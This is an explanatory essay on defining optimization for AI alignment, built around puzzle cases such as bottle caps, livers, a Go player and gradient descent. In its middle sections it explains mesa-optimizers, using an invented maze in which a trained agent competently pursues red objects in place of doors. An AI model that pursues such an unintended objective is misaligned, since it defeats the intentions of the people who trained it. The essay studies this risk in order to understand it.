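# Thermostats, bottle caps and evolution as puzzle cases for teaching what optimization is

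## What optimization means and what a puzzle case is for

Optimization, in ordinary use, means finding or producing the best available option by some standard. Engineers optimize the shape of a wing, and a machine learning program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network makes few errors. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use the word often because many of their worries concern systems that push the world toward some outcome. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page by a group working on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason), reports that these researchers agree the concept is central but disagree about what it is.

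A newcomer raised this problem in June 2026 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion, in a question titled *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* The newcomer had been reading about AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. Much of that writing assumes a difference between a system that executes a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and a system that pursues an outcome despite constraints. The newcomer asked whether there is an accepted threshold between the two or whether it depends on who is looking.

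The reply called this "kind of an open research question" and offered a rough guide: the more reliably something reaches one target, from different starting conditions and despite obstacles, the more it is like an optimizer. It also commented on language models and linked two older posts, Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* and an essay by Alex Flint about what he calls optimizing systems. The newcomer answered that being an optimizer was starting to look like a matter of degree.

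That is a fair answer to give a beginner, but it leaves a good deal open. The rough guide is based only on behavior. Filan wants a definition that refers to a thing's internal algorithm, while Flint looks at how a whole physical system changes over time. Anyone who follows both links therefore finds two different ideas of where to look for optimization, each based on a few everyday examples.

### The vocabulary, on the way to work

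Suppose a woman starts a new job and has to choose a route to the office. The ring road takes 35 minutes, the high street 28 and the toll bridge 24. She compares the three and takes the bridge.

She has used an *objective function*, a rule that scores possible outcomes so that she can rank them. Hers is the number of minutes, and lower is better. The best route depends on the rule as well as the roads. If the bridge has a £3 toll and she decides that a pound is worth five minutes to her, her score becomes minutes plus five times the toll in pounds. The bridge now scores 24 + 15 = 39, so the high street is better, with 28.

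She considered several options, scored them with the rule and kept the one that scored well. This process is called *search*. It doesn't have to be exhaustive. For example, she never looked at the thousands of less sensible routes through the suburbs.

The *optimizer* is the part of a system that supposedly does the optimizing. Here that is clearly the woman, or her brain. In other cases the "-er" can mislead, because, as Dovetail's page *Optimizer* warns, a system can undergo optimization without containing a separate thing that performs it. What qualifies as an optimizer is in dispute, so the definition has to stay loose for now.

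Now she writes the high street directions on a card and gives it to a colleague. The card is an *optimized object*, something an optimizer has shaped to serve an end. It gets the colleague to work in 28 minutes, but it doesn't compare routes. When the council closes the high street one morning, the woman works out another way in, while the colleague, who has only the card, is stuck at the barrier.

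Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same contrast as one between purpose and goal. A system's purpose is what someone has optimized it to do, and its goal is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Other writers reject parts of this definition, but it is the strictest in common use and a convenient one to compare the others with.

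A card can also be made in more than one way. The woman might have worked out the best route from a map, or she might have tried a different road each week and kept the directions that got her there fastest. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* makes this distinction between behavior guided by predictions about an outcome and behavior selected because it achieved the outcome. The finished card is the same either way, which helps explain why people so easily mistake something well selected for something that plans.

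The last term is *goal-directed*, which describes a system whose behavior is well explained or predicted by a goal. A neighbor who sees the woman take different roads on different days and always arrive by nine can predict tomorrow's drive by assuming that she wants to be in by nine. After ten years, she might drive the same road out of habit. She would still arrive by nine, as the neighbor expects, but she would no longer be comparing roads. She would still be goal-directed if the term describes behavior, but not if it describes internal workings, at least until a road closure made her compare roads again. Accounts differ on which of these the term describes, and much of the disagreement over optimizers comes from the same question.

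### Why alignment researchers want the distinction

Training a neural network is a search in which the training algorithm tries adjustments to the network's parameters and keeps those that improve a score. Every trained network is therefore an optimized object, like the card. It is harder to find out whether the network is also an optimizer, like the woman.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the network it produces runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training might produce a mesa-optimizer because a model that must give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs can do better by planning than by memorizing an answer for every situation. The book adds that this can happen whenever someone trains a flexible model by gradient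 descent (the usual method of adjusting parameters step by step), even when the task is only to predict the next word.

Nobody writes the inner objective down, and training determines it only as far as the training data allow. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an invented maze task. The reward, O_base, is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A different rule, O_alt, gives 1 for reaching anything red. The two rules give the same score in every training maze, so the scores don't favor an agent that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the door-seeker still scores 1 on the intended reward, while the red-seeker goes efficiently to a red object and scores 0.

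A system that runs no search can also learn a wrong rule. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a classifier that learns "white" as the sign of a dog because that worked on its training pictures. Search changes how a system fails. A network that had memorized turns would get lost in a new maze, while a network that searches can find its way through the new maze to the wrong thing. The searching network's competence carries over but its objective does not, which is the more dangerous way for a powerful system to fail. Someone who could tell in advance whether a network searches would know which failure to prepare for.

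This is an argument about what could happen, and the maze is an illustration rather than an experiment. Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. In a footnote, they also acknowledged assuming that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, although it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for that. This matters for the choice of definition because, if a system can pursue a coherent and unwanted objective without searching, a test that looks for search will miss systems we should worry about.

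### Testing a definition by cases

Philosophers have long approached disputes of this kind by stating a definition, looking for an example that it misclassifies, and then revising the definition. PhilPapers' *Conceptual analysis* describes the ideal result as a list of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so that a thing is an X if and only if it meets all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* describes two kinds of counterexample to such a definition. Something that meets all the conditions but is not an X shows that they are not sufficient, and an X that fails a condition shows that the condition is not necessary.

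The standard example concerns knowledge, which philosophers commonly defined as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published his objections in 1963. Keeble retells one of them in *The Philosophical Method of Exception*. Smith and Jones apply for the same job. The chief executive strongly suggests to Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the successful candidate will have ten coins in his pocket. Then Smith gets the job, and he turns out to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, yet few people want to call it knowledge.

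The same thing happens quickly with optimization. Suppose a learner proposes that an optimizer is anything that reliably brings about a high-scoring result. The direction card qualifies, since whoever follows it arrives in 28 minutes. Most people balk at that. The learner can revise the definition, say by requiring that the thing compare alternatives, or accept the odd result, call the card a very weak optimizer, and argue that the definition is useful in other cases.

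Suppose the learner revises the definition, and consider someone who takes the shortest path across an empty field, straight to the gate, without comparing it with any other. The new definition excludes her, though many people would say she was minimizing distance. The revision has made a definition that was too broad too narrow. Filan criticized one style of definition on both grounds, first with things that satisfy it but do not seem to optimize, and later, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, with optimizers that do not satisfy it.

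A *puzzle case* is a simple borderline example where a definition conflicts with most people's intuition. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, the philosopher Edouard Machery distinguishes between using cases to illustrate a theory, to provoke puzzlement and get people theorizing, and to assess a claim or definition. He doesn't object to the first two uses, but he thinks the third, at least as philosophers practice it, is indefensible.

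Part of his account is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion. He argues that we judge philosophical cases the way we judge situations in a newspaper story, by drawing on all our relevant beliefs rather than on a special faculty. On that view, the judgment "obviously a card isn't an optimizer" is only as reliable as the speaker's beliefs about cards and optimizing. Those beliefs are probably fine, but the speaker's beliefs about the inside of a large neural network may be poor, and the speaker can't tell this from how obvious a judgment feels.

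Machery also distinguishes the superficial content of a case from its target content, the part that bears on the issue. The coins in Smith's pocket are superficial, and so is the card, because spoken directions would make the same point. A learner who comes away with a fact about cards has missed the target content.

Keeble suggests that definitions may not have to be watertight. If we define a sock as an article of clothing worn on the foot, the definition also covers stockings, and nobody minds. Perhaps we can keep a definition that fits the great majority of cases and set the exotic ones aside. This seems right for socks, but it is riskier for a definition of optimization that people mean to apply to trained networks, because those networks may resemble the exotic cases more than the familiar ones. How much a counterexample matters depends on what the definition is for. If a definition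 sorts networks well but misclassifies stationery, an alignment researcher might reasonably accept it.

### Deconfusion and its shortage of feedback

Alignment researchers call this kind of work *deconfusion*. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a strategy post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The work can involve theorems and software, but Soares values a result for the confusion it clears up rather than the engineering it makes possible. He gives the example of wondering, at ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer confused. He didn't have the ability of Georg Cantor, the mathematician who built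 the modern theory of infinite sets, but he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He concludes that deconfusion passes from one person to another, which is the reason to think that anyone can teach it.

Optimization has not reached that stage. Soares wrote that if pressed to explain what he meant by the word, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense himself. He also acknowledged that progress is hard to see. Both outsiders and insiders had to judge MIRI's results mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

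A programmer with a wrong idea soon gets an error message, but a learner can have a muddled idea of an optimizer for years without anything going wrong to reveal it. A puzzle case is about the closest thing to a test, because the learner has to apply the definition to get an answer, which another person can check against their own judgment.

Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, describes a game for doing this with other people. A Builder makes a proposal, a Breaker looks for counterexamples, and the Builder then fixes the argument or states a further assumption. Demski took the game from a research report on another alignment problem and says that it is, to an extent, the ordinary philosophical method. He prefers to treat it as cooperative. A good Breaker targets the central idea of a proposal, so that one counterexample rules out many similar proposals. When researchers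 play the game on plans for safe AI, he writes, certain terms repeatedly come up and block progress, including "optimization" and "agent".

One commenter objected that the game pushes people toward a tiny, contorted subset of the possible solutions, because they treat each speculative danger as settled when experiments could narrow the uncertainty. Demski replied that the Builder can answer a counterexample with that kind of evidence. He allowed that people might overweight counterexamples, but suspected a flaw in how he applied the method rather than in the method itself. The objection is partly right about optimization, because researchers can study empirically whether a given network compares options before it acts. But they can't settle by measurement whether "optimizer" ought to mean something that compares options, so they still need arguments and cases for that question.

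### The cases

The same few examples recur often. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* calls the capped bottle the canonical example, and a wiki page titled *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists a thermostat, a plant, a game-playing search algorithm and a simple image-recognizing network among the systems for trying out competing terms.

A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. A liver keeps its owner alive, and so keeps money coming into the owner's bank account. A ball released anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom. A tree keeps growing upward after someone pulls off a piece of its bark. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Natural selection has produced organisms that are very good at reproducing, without any mind choosing them. A language model, or any other policy a machine has learned,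 can act as if it had a purpose, though its training never wrote one into it in a form that a person can simply read.

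## The bottle cap and the liver: causing a result without optimizing for it

A bottle cap makes a large difference to whether water stays in a bottle. One natural definition of optimization uses such differences, saying that a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is met much better than it would be if the system did not exist or if something random took its place. This is a *counterfactual definition* because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. It is attractive because people can apply it to an unfamiliar machine without knowing how it works, by removing or scrambling the machine and seeing what gets worse.

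### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, put a number on this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. If p is the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then

optimization power in bits = log2(1/p)

Halving the target adds one bit. Someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, which is worth 2 bits. A result that only one random try in a million would match is worth 19.9 bits.

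The example with eight outcomes comes from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures. The paper also suggests reading p as a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent had not acted or had taken some default action. This makes the measure counterfactual, so for a bottle cap, p is the chance that the water would have stayed in without the cap.

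Suppose a man carries a bottle of water in his bag, and without its cap the bottle would keep its water on 1 trip in 1,000. When the cap keeps the water in, p = 1/1,000, so the cap scores log2(1,000) = 9.97 bits, or about 10. When the cap fails, every possible outcome is at least as good as the spill, so p = 1 and the cap scores log2(1) = 0 bits. If it fails on 1 trip in 100, its average is 0.99 × 9.97, or about 9.9 bits per trip.

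The answer depends heavily on the comparison, as a few more invented figures show.

| Comparison | Chance that the water stays in | Credit to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Open bottle in a bag | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Bottle in a bag with a wad of paper in the neck | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| Open bottle on a shelf | 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits |

The cap is the same in every row. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this difficulty by asking what exactly "a million random tries" means. In the discussion of the 2023 review, one commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley but hard in a desert, and argued that choosing the right default is essentially the whole problem. If we knew how likely each outcome was by default, we would know most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

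Yudkowsky meant the number to measure how surprising an outcome would be if there were no optimization process around, not to pick out which object is the optimizer. A large number is then evidence that an optimizer was at work somewhere in the outcome's history. He calls a Toyota Corolla an optimized object, and he would presumably say the same of a cap, whose ten bits reflect its designer's work.

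The number of bits needs careful reading even as evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that if every optimizer we know of would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The bottle cap is a problem for the counterfactual definition, but we can reject that definition and still use Yudkowsky's bits, much as we can measure an object's length without defining "object" as a thing that has length.

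### The argument from the cap

Filan's 2018 post begins with the worry that a programmer might train a controller, a network that takes in an observation and returns an action, without realizing that the controller itself optimizes. He wants a definition of optimization that someone could check against the program before running it.

He considers the counterfactual definition for this purpose, and attributes versions of it to the researchers Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. He argues against it using an example from Abram Demski.

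1. Assume that a system optimizes for whatever goes much better than it would without the system, or with something random in its place.
2. Without the lid, or with a loose or punctured lid, the water would probably evaporate or spill. With the lid on, the water stays in the bottle much more reliably.
3. Therefore the lid is optimizing for the water to stay in the bottle.
4. But the lid is not optimizing for anything. It is a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it to keep water in.
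5. Therefore the definition is wrong.

Nobody disputes that bottle caps keep water in, so a defender of the counterfactual definition has to accept the odd result that the cap is an optimizer, though a feeble ten-bit one. Filan judges that the cap isn't an optimizer and doesn't argue for this at length, but we can draw an argument from his purpose. Training selects networks for doing well at their task, so any useful trained network does far better at it than a random network would. The counterfactual definition therefore counts every useful network as an optimizer, which doesn't help a programmer tell which controllers to worry about.

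A better defense, which Filan concedes makes the cap a weak counterexample, uses a condition Yudkowsky adds, that we should describe something as an optimizer only if no simpler description is adequate. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to come up heads. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. For example, the neighbor of the woman driving to work could predict when she would arrive but not which road she would take. The cap is like the coin, because "a rigid disc that fits the neck of the bottle" is short and predicts everything the cap will do. With the extra condition, the cap is therefore not an optimizer and the definition survives.

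Filan is uncomfortable with this defense. A program might search for good moves in a game but have complicated flaws, all of them visible in its source code. Someone with the code could predict each move by working through it, without mentioning goals. Under Yudkowsky's condition, the program would then no longer be an optimizer, even though it still searches for good moves. Yudkowsky accepts this sort of consequence. He calls the condition epistemic, meaning it concerns what an observer knows, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human being as a set of moving parts. One commenter concluded that playing checkers no longer takes any optimization power, since a program can now play it provably correctly. Another answered that a problem can have a known solution and still require optimization to produce it.

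A commenter on Filan's post went further and argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. Bubbles in boiling water seem to be born, grow, split and die, but they look much less alive to someone who knows the physics. A reply offered a counterexample, UCB, which is a standard algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. Someone can understand every physical detail of a machine that runs UCB, and be able to build another, and the machine still seems to be running an optimization algorithm.

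This reply seems right to me about the intuition, and the practical point is even stronger. Alignment researchers hope to understand networks better, so a definition under which systems stop counting as optimizers once they are better understood is of little use to them.

### The liver and the bank balance

Filan therefore looked for a case where the simpler-description defense would not work, and chose his own liver. Without it, or with a very different one, he would die and stop earning, and his bank balance would be much lower. So the liver passes the counterfactual test for the goal of a high bank balance.

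The liver also meets the extra condition, or comes close. It is a complicated organ with no short mechanical description like "rigid disc". Filan says it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do, with the rest of his body unchanged, that would leave him with much more money. So "it does whatever is best for the bank balance" is a brief description that narrows down the behavior of a complicated organ. Filan even grants that this description is more precise than the textbook account, on which the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. One commenter couldn't see why. The reason may be that many different livers would fit the textbook account, while far fewer would keep the balance as high.

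Still, it seems wrong to say that a liver is trying to make its owner rich. Filan instead explains the link between his liver and his money through evolution, which favored organisms that reproduce a lot. The traits that help with that have much to do with his having money. The liver also helps with digestion, without which he couldn't earn anything.

The liver raises a different problem from the cap. Filan allows that it "sort of optimises" some aspects of digestion, so his complaint is mainly that the definition gives it the wrong goal. Under the removal test, a part optimizes for everything that depends on it. If the liver's owner runs marathons and writes letters to the newspaper, the test implies that his liver is optimizing for those too, and so are his heart and lungs.

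A defender can answer that we should choose the goal that best describes the organ. Commenters suggested that "health" is a better description than "bank balance", because the liver affects the balance only through health. That is reasonable, but it requires a rule for choosing among goals. If the rule is closeness of fit, the best goal is always the thing's exact physical effects, so a liver counts as maximizing exactly what it does. A penalty for complicated goals would prevent this, but one commenter noted that what counts as complicated depends on the speaker. "Health" is the simple description for most of us, while a medical scientist may find the textbook account nearly as simple and much more informative.

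### An optimizer that fails the test

The cap and the liver are meant to show that something can pass the counterfactual test without being an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that an optimizer can also fail the test. He adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility in which Alice decides to shoot Bob, and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, yet she seems responsible because the chip never activated.

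In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go fairly well. He imagines the results of various moves and plays those that make him more likely to win. Shin Jinseo, a famous Go master, is standing behind him without his knowledge and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing terribly. Removing Filan, or rearranging his parts at random, would therefore make his side more likely to win.

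Suppose Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%. When Filan wins, the chance of doing as well without him was 0.99, so his score is log2(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits. The bottle cap's score was 10 bits. By this measure, the cap optimizes about seven hundred times as much as Filan, even though he is working out how to win.

A commenter doubted that the example works. If Filan's only goal were for his side to win, keeping Shin out of the game would be a mistake, and it would be fair to say that he optimizes badly for winning. But perhaps his real goal is to win by himself, or to have fun, and removing him would certainly harm those goals.

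But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the same commenter saw that this causes a problem. The commenter imagined another Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. People have given her overwhelming evidence that the button creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we judged her by results alone, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To get her goal right, we have to consider what she believes, and the same is true of the Go player. The test then depends on what goes on inside the system, as Filan thought a definition should, and not only on what happens when we take the system away.

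### Searching inside

Filan's 2018 post gives no replacement definition, but it does give a model example, gradient ascent (the uphill version of gradient descent). We can recognize gradient ascent as an optimization algorithm because we can see from the algorithm, without running it, that each step improves the score a little.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a definition of this kind the following year, in which an optimizer searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective it explicitly represents. Their example of something that isn't an optimizer is a bottle cap, which runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the human who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. They say much the same of image classifiers, which training has optimized to make few errors but which generally don't optimize anything themselves.

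The definition also works well for the other cases. A liver doesn't compare ways of being a liver and pick the one that earns the most money. The Go player does compare moves, so he counts as optimizing no matter who is standing behind him.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that we can describe anything, including a bottle cap, as pursuing a goal, since we can always write down an objective that gives 1 for doing what the thing in fact does and 0 for anything else. A bottle cap scores perfectly on such an objective, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

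Filan questioned Evan Hubinger about the definition in 2021 on AXRP, Filan's interview podcast. He asked why optimizers shouldn't be defined by behavior, suggesting that training selects networks mostly for their behavior and that nobody could say much about their insides. Hubinger replied that behavior in training can't distinguish a network that searches from one that has a collection of rules of thumb. He said the kind of network that training produces depends on which internal structures the training method favors, and that we can't begin to estimate this without saying what an optimizer looks like inside.

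This is a good reason to want an internal definition, but it doesn't make one easy to apply. When Filan asked how often trained networks met the definition, Hubinger said he had no idea, though he guessed that most at the time did not.

Filan also tested the words "explicitly represented" with a deliberately silly program. It is supposed to get through a maze quickly, but its variable "my_utility" mistakenly holds the length of the path, and its function "my_maximizer" mistakenly finds the minimum. The two errors cancel out, so the program takes the shortest path. Anyone who reads only the names will think its objective is the longest path. Hubinger said that the real objective is the negative of the one named, and that this shows how badly a partial view of a program can mislead.

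Filan's underlying point was harder to answer. Real optimizers seldom reach the true maximum of anything. If we don't trust the labels, we may be tempted to say that the objective is whatever the program achieves, and then we are back to judging by behavior. Hubinger responded by limiting the definition to systems whose workings are naturally described as a search with a fairly coherent objective, and he acknowledged that some systems worth worrying about may not fit that description.

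### Are people optimizers?

Humans may be among the exceptions. Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that humans clearly fail the definition because most of the optimizing we do is implicit. This is awkward, since humans are supposed to be the standard example of optimizers produced by another optimization process, evolution.

On the podcast, Filan said that he jumps at a loud noise, conducts an interview because it is in his calendar, and cooks when he is hungry. None of this looks like a survey of all possible courses of action. Hubinger answered that comparing every option before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people clearly search and plan some of the time, and may use that planning to revise the habits they follow the rest of the time. He concluded that humans qualify as optimizers, although as a "relatively non-central"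 example.

His answer is convincing about search, since most people have at some time compared two jobs or two flats. It is less convincing about the explicit objective. Someone choosing a flat weighs the rent against the light and the noise, but it is doubtful that any part of the brain holds the scoring rule in a form we could point to. The rule is probably somewhere in the connections between neurons, but if that is enough to make an objective explicit, the word "explicitly" excludes very little.

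The search half of the definition is therefore more secure than the explicit-objective half. Search separates the Go player from the bottle cap, so the cap would still not qualify as an optimizer if the definition dropped the requirement for an explicit objective, while people would fit it more easily.

Barnett's objection also matters in practice, because a test for search would miss a system that pursued the wrong thing without searching. For example, researchers have discussed a small network that runs no explicit search but learns, in a game of chests and keys, to go to the nearest key as if the point were to collect keys. Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, said he was sympathetic to the view that talk of learned optimizers is too specific to capture the practical worry.

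### Repairs that do without search

Commenters on Filan's post had meanwhile tried to save part of the original test. One proposed changing its conclusion: if a goal is met much better because a thing exists, we should infer that the thing is *downstream* of an optimizer for that goal. This fits the bottle cap well, and Filan agreed that the point was important.

He also found counterexamples. Without the earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, so by the new test the crust is downstream of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter replied that the thing must also be *causally* downstream, meaning that the optimizer helped to bring it about. That excludes the crust, which existed long before the hotels. But the amended test is only useful to someone who can already recognize an optimizer, and it can't help with Filan's controller. We already know that a trained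 network is downstream of an optimizer, because we trained it, but we want to know whether the network is itself an optimizer.

Filan saw more promise in the idea that some goals are natural subgoals of others, as digestion is a subgoal of staying alive. The concept of a subgoal is about computation, so a theory of subgoals might lead toward the internal account he wanted.

Another commenter suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect it, and have a connection from sensing to acting that tends to raise some score. A bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. A liver responds to the state of the blood but not to its owner's bank balance, so it isn't optimizing the balance. The test is simple and gets both cases right, and an engineer could check it. Its weakness is that "option" is vague. The commenter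 admitted that a bubble rising through water might qualify if we say it had the option of going another way, and accepted that fuzziness. A thermostat would clearly qualify, though whether it should is a separate question.

One proposal was a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. It would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, and no human, however clever, could remove it. Perhaps, then, an optimizer is something that succeeds across many environments, even hostile ones.

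This captures something the removal test missed, because that test compares the cap with its absence in a single situation. But the result now depends on which situations we count and how we weight them. Another commenter objected that a boulder does better than a person in plenty of contexts and tasks. A boulder stays put through storms, fires and centuries of neglect, so it will beat any guard if we weight those circumstances heavily enough. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) develops a related idea into a definition that he says resolves Filan's cases.

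In a later review of his own post, Filan said he still endorsed it and that it expressed a view that shapes his research, namely that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought its main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoids the counterexamples, ideally one that would let people determine whether a controller is an optimizer without running it. As far as he knew, nobody had produced one, and he didn't think the post had started a fruitful public conversation. The 2019 definition partly meets this request because it specifies search as the thing to look for, but it gives no procedure for recognizing search in several million numerical weights.

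### Using the cases with a learner

The bottle cap challenges the intuition that whatever reliably produces a result must be working toward it. It is a good guide in everyday life, where if the bins are always out on time, somebody in the house is probably making sure of it. A learner who has relied on this intuition may need the liver example as well, because the cap is easy to dismiss as too simple to count.

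A mentor might then ask what happens if someone loosens the cap by half a turn and leaves it. The learner will probably say that nothing happens until somebody tightens it. The mentor can then ask whether the cap would be an optimizer if it turned itself back, and whether it would matter if it did so with a spring or by working out which way to turn. A learner who says yes to the first question is starting to define optimization by how a system responds to disturbance. If they hesitate over the second, they still care about how the system works inside.

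Something can be an optimizer even if somebody designed it. A chess program is as much a designed object as a bottle cap, and it compares a great many moves before it plays one. We know that a cap runs no search because it is a piece of molded plastic, and the fact that somebody designed it isn't evidence either way. Likewise, it is comforting but wrong to infer from the fact that training did the optimizing that a trained network only carries out the result.

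## The ball in a valley and the tree: settling into a state as optimization

If someone kicks a ball up the side of a valley, it rolls back down, whereas a loose bottle cap stays loose until somebody tightens it. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint bases a definition of optimization on this difference. Applying the definition doesn't require finding a search inside a system, or even identifying which part of the system does the optimizing.

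Flint starts with a whole physical system, such as the ball together with the valley. Its *configuration space* is the set of all arrangements it could be in. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, toward a smaller *target configuration set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. For the ball, the basin is every starting position in the valley, and the target is the bottom.

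Flint also imagines a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down some walls at night, the crew rebuilds them in the morning, and the chamber still ends up with the house in the blueprint. But if the intruder scrambles the chamber so thoroughly that no living people remain, no house will appear. Flint says that a system pushed out of its basin in this way "dies".

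Few computer programs recover like this. Overwriting an important variable in a running web server will probably cause a wrong answer or a crash. Flint therefore finds it remarkable that optimization algorithms recover, and he demonstrates this with a program of a few lines.

### The square root of two by hand

The program looks for the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)², a score that is 0 when x² is exactly 2 and positive otherwise. It starts with a guess, works out the slope of the score there and moves the guess a little way downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.1, which is convenient for working by hand, the rule is

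new x = x − 0.1 × 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so the next guess is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The slope there is only −0.224, so the next guess is 1.422. That is slightly too high, so the slope is now positive and the rule lowers the guess to 1.409. The guesses overshoot by less and less until they settle at 1.41421.

Suppose someone pauses the program at 1.409 and overwrites x with 0.5. The next guesses are 0.85, 1.284, 1.464, 1.380, 1.433, 1.402 and 1.421. After seven updates, x is again within 0.01 of the root, so the interference delayed the program but didn't change the answer.

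Flint mistakenly writes that the first guess can be any number. Finding this error is useful for a learner because the starting points that fail show where the basin ends.

| First guess | Next guesses | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 1.422, 1.409 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.4, −1.422, −1.409 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −1.75, −1.006, −1.404 | −√2 |
| 3 | −5.4, 53.3, about −60,000 | grows without limit |

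The score is the same for x and −x, so its graph has two valleys with a ridge between them at 0. A start at −1 settles into the negative valley, while a start at exactly 0 stays on the ridge because the slope there is zero. At 3 the slope is so steep that the rule moves the guess past both valleys, to where the slope is steeper still. A smaller step widens the basin but doesn't remove its edge. With Flint's own step size of 0.001, the guesses diverge from any start beyond about 22.4.

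−√2 is also a square root of two. If we count both roots as the target, −1 is inside the basin, while 0 and 3 are still outside it. The program is the same either way, so a basin depends on the choice of target as well as on the system. This matters for several of the other examples.

### Three ways to compare optimizing systems

The first of Flint's three proposed measures is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube. Now suppose the valley also contains an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but the robot lifts it over. Flint concludes that the valley with the robot optimizes more strongly, and that the two systems lie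 on a continuous scale with no sharp line between them.

The robot also has weaknesses that the ball lacks. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, while hardly any change that small would keep a ball from rolling downhill. Flint doesn't say how to weigh the disturbances a system survives against those it doesn't, so "more robust" is clear only when one system survives everything the other does and more.

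*Duality* is the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. The robot and the ball divide easily. The system recovers from most disturbances to the ball but from few to the robot's circuits. One commenter thought this contrast a useful but unreliable clue, since a well-built AI might keep working when one of its servers failed.

The last measure is *retargetability*, whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target that it would reach just as well. Reversing a sign in the robot's code would make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. Changing the 2 in Flint's program to a 3 makes it settle at √3. Without the robot, no such tiny change would give the ball a new resting place, because that would take a new valley. Flint suggests that retargetability may capture something close to the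 idea of an agent.

### Billiard balls, a satellite and a tree

According to Flint, billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system. If someone moves one of them, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so they don't tend toward any particular one. He says the same of a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push rather than returning to the old one.

The satellite is a good example, although Flint later muddles it by calling its orbit a limit cycle. In dynamical systems theory, the study of how states change over time, a limit cycle is an isolated loop, and in the usual examples nearby states move toward it. A satellite's orbit has other possible orbits right beside it, and the satellite stays in whichever one it enters.

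The billiard table is a less convincing example of a system that doesn't optimize. Flint says the balls always come to rest. In the example of the ball in the valley, he counts velocity as something that can be disturbed, so we should be able to count it here too. The states in which every ball is still are then a tiny fraction of all possible states. The table reaches one of them after any shot, and moving a ball only delays this. So by Flint's definition, the table is an optimizing system with stillness as its target. Similarly, a commenter on the essay observed that the temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any starting pattern. Flint could call these targets uninteresting, but his definition doesn't require a target to be interesting.

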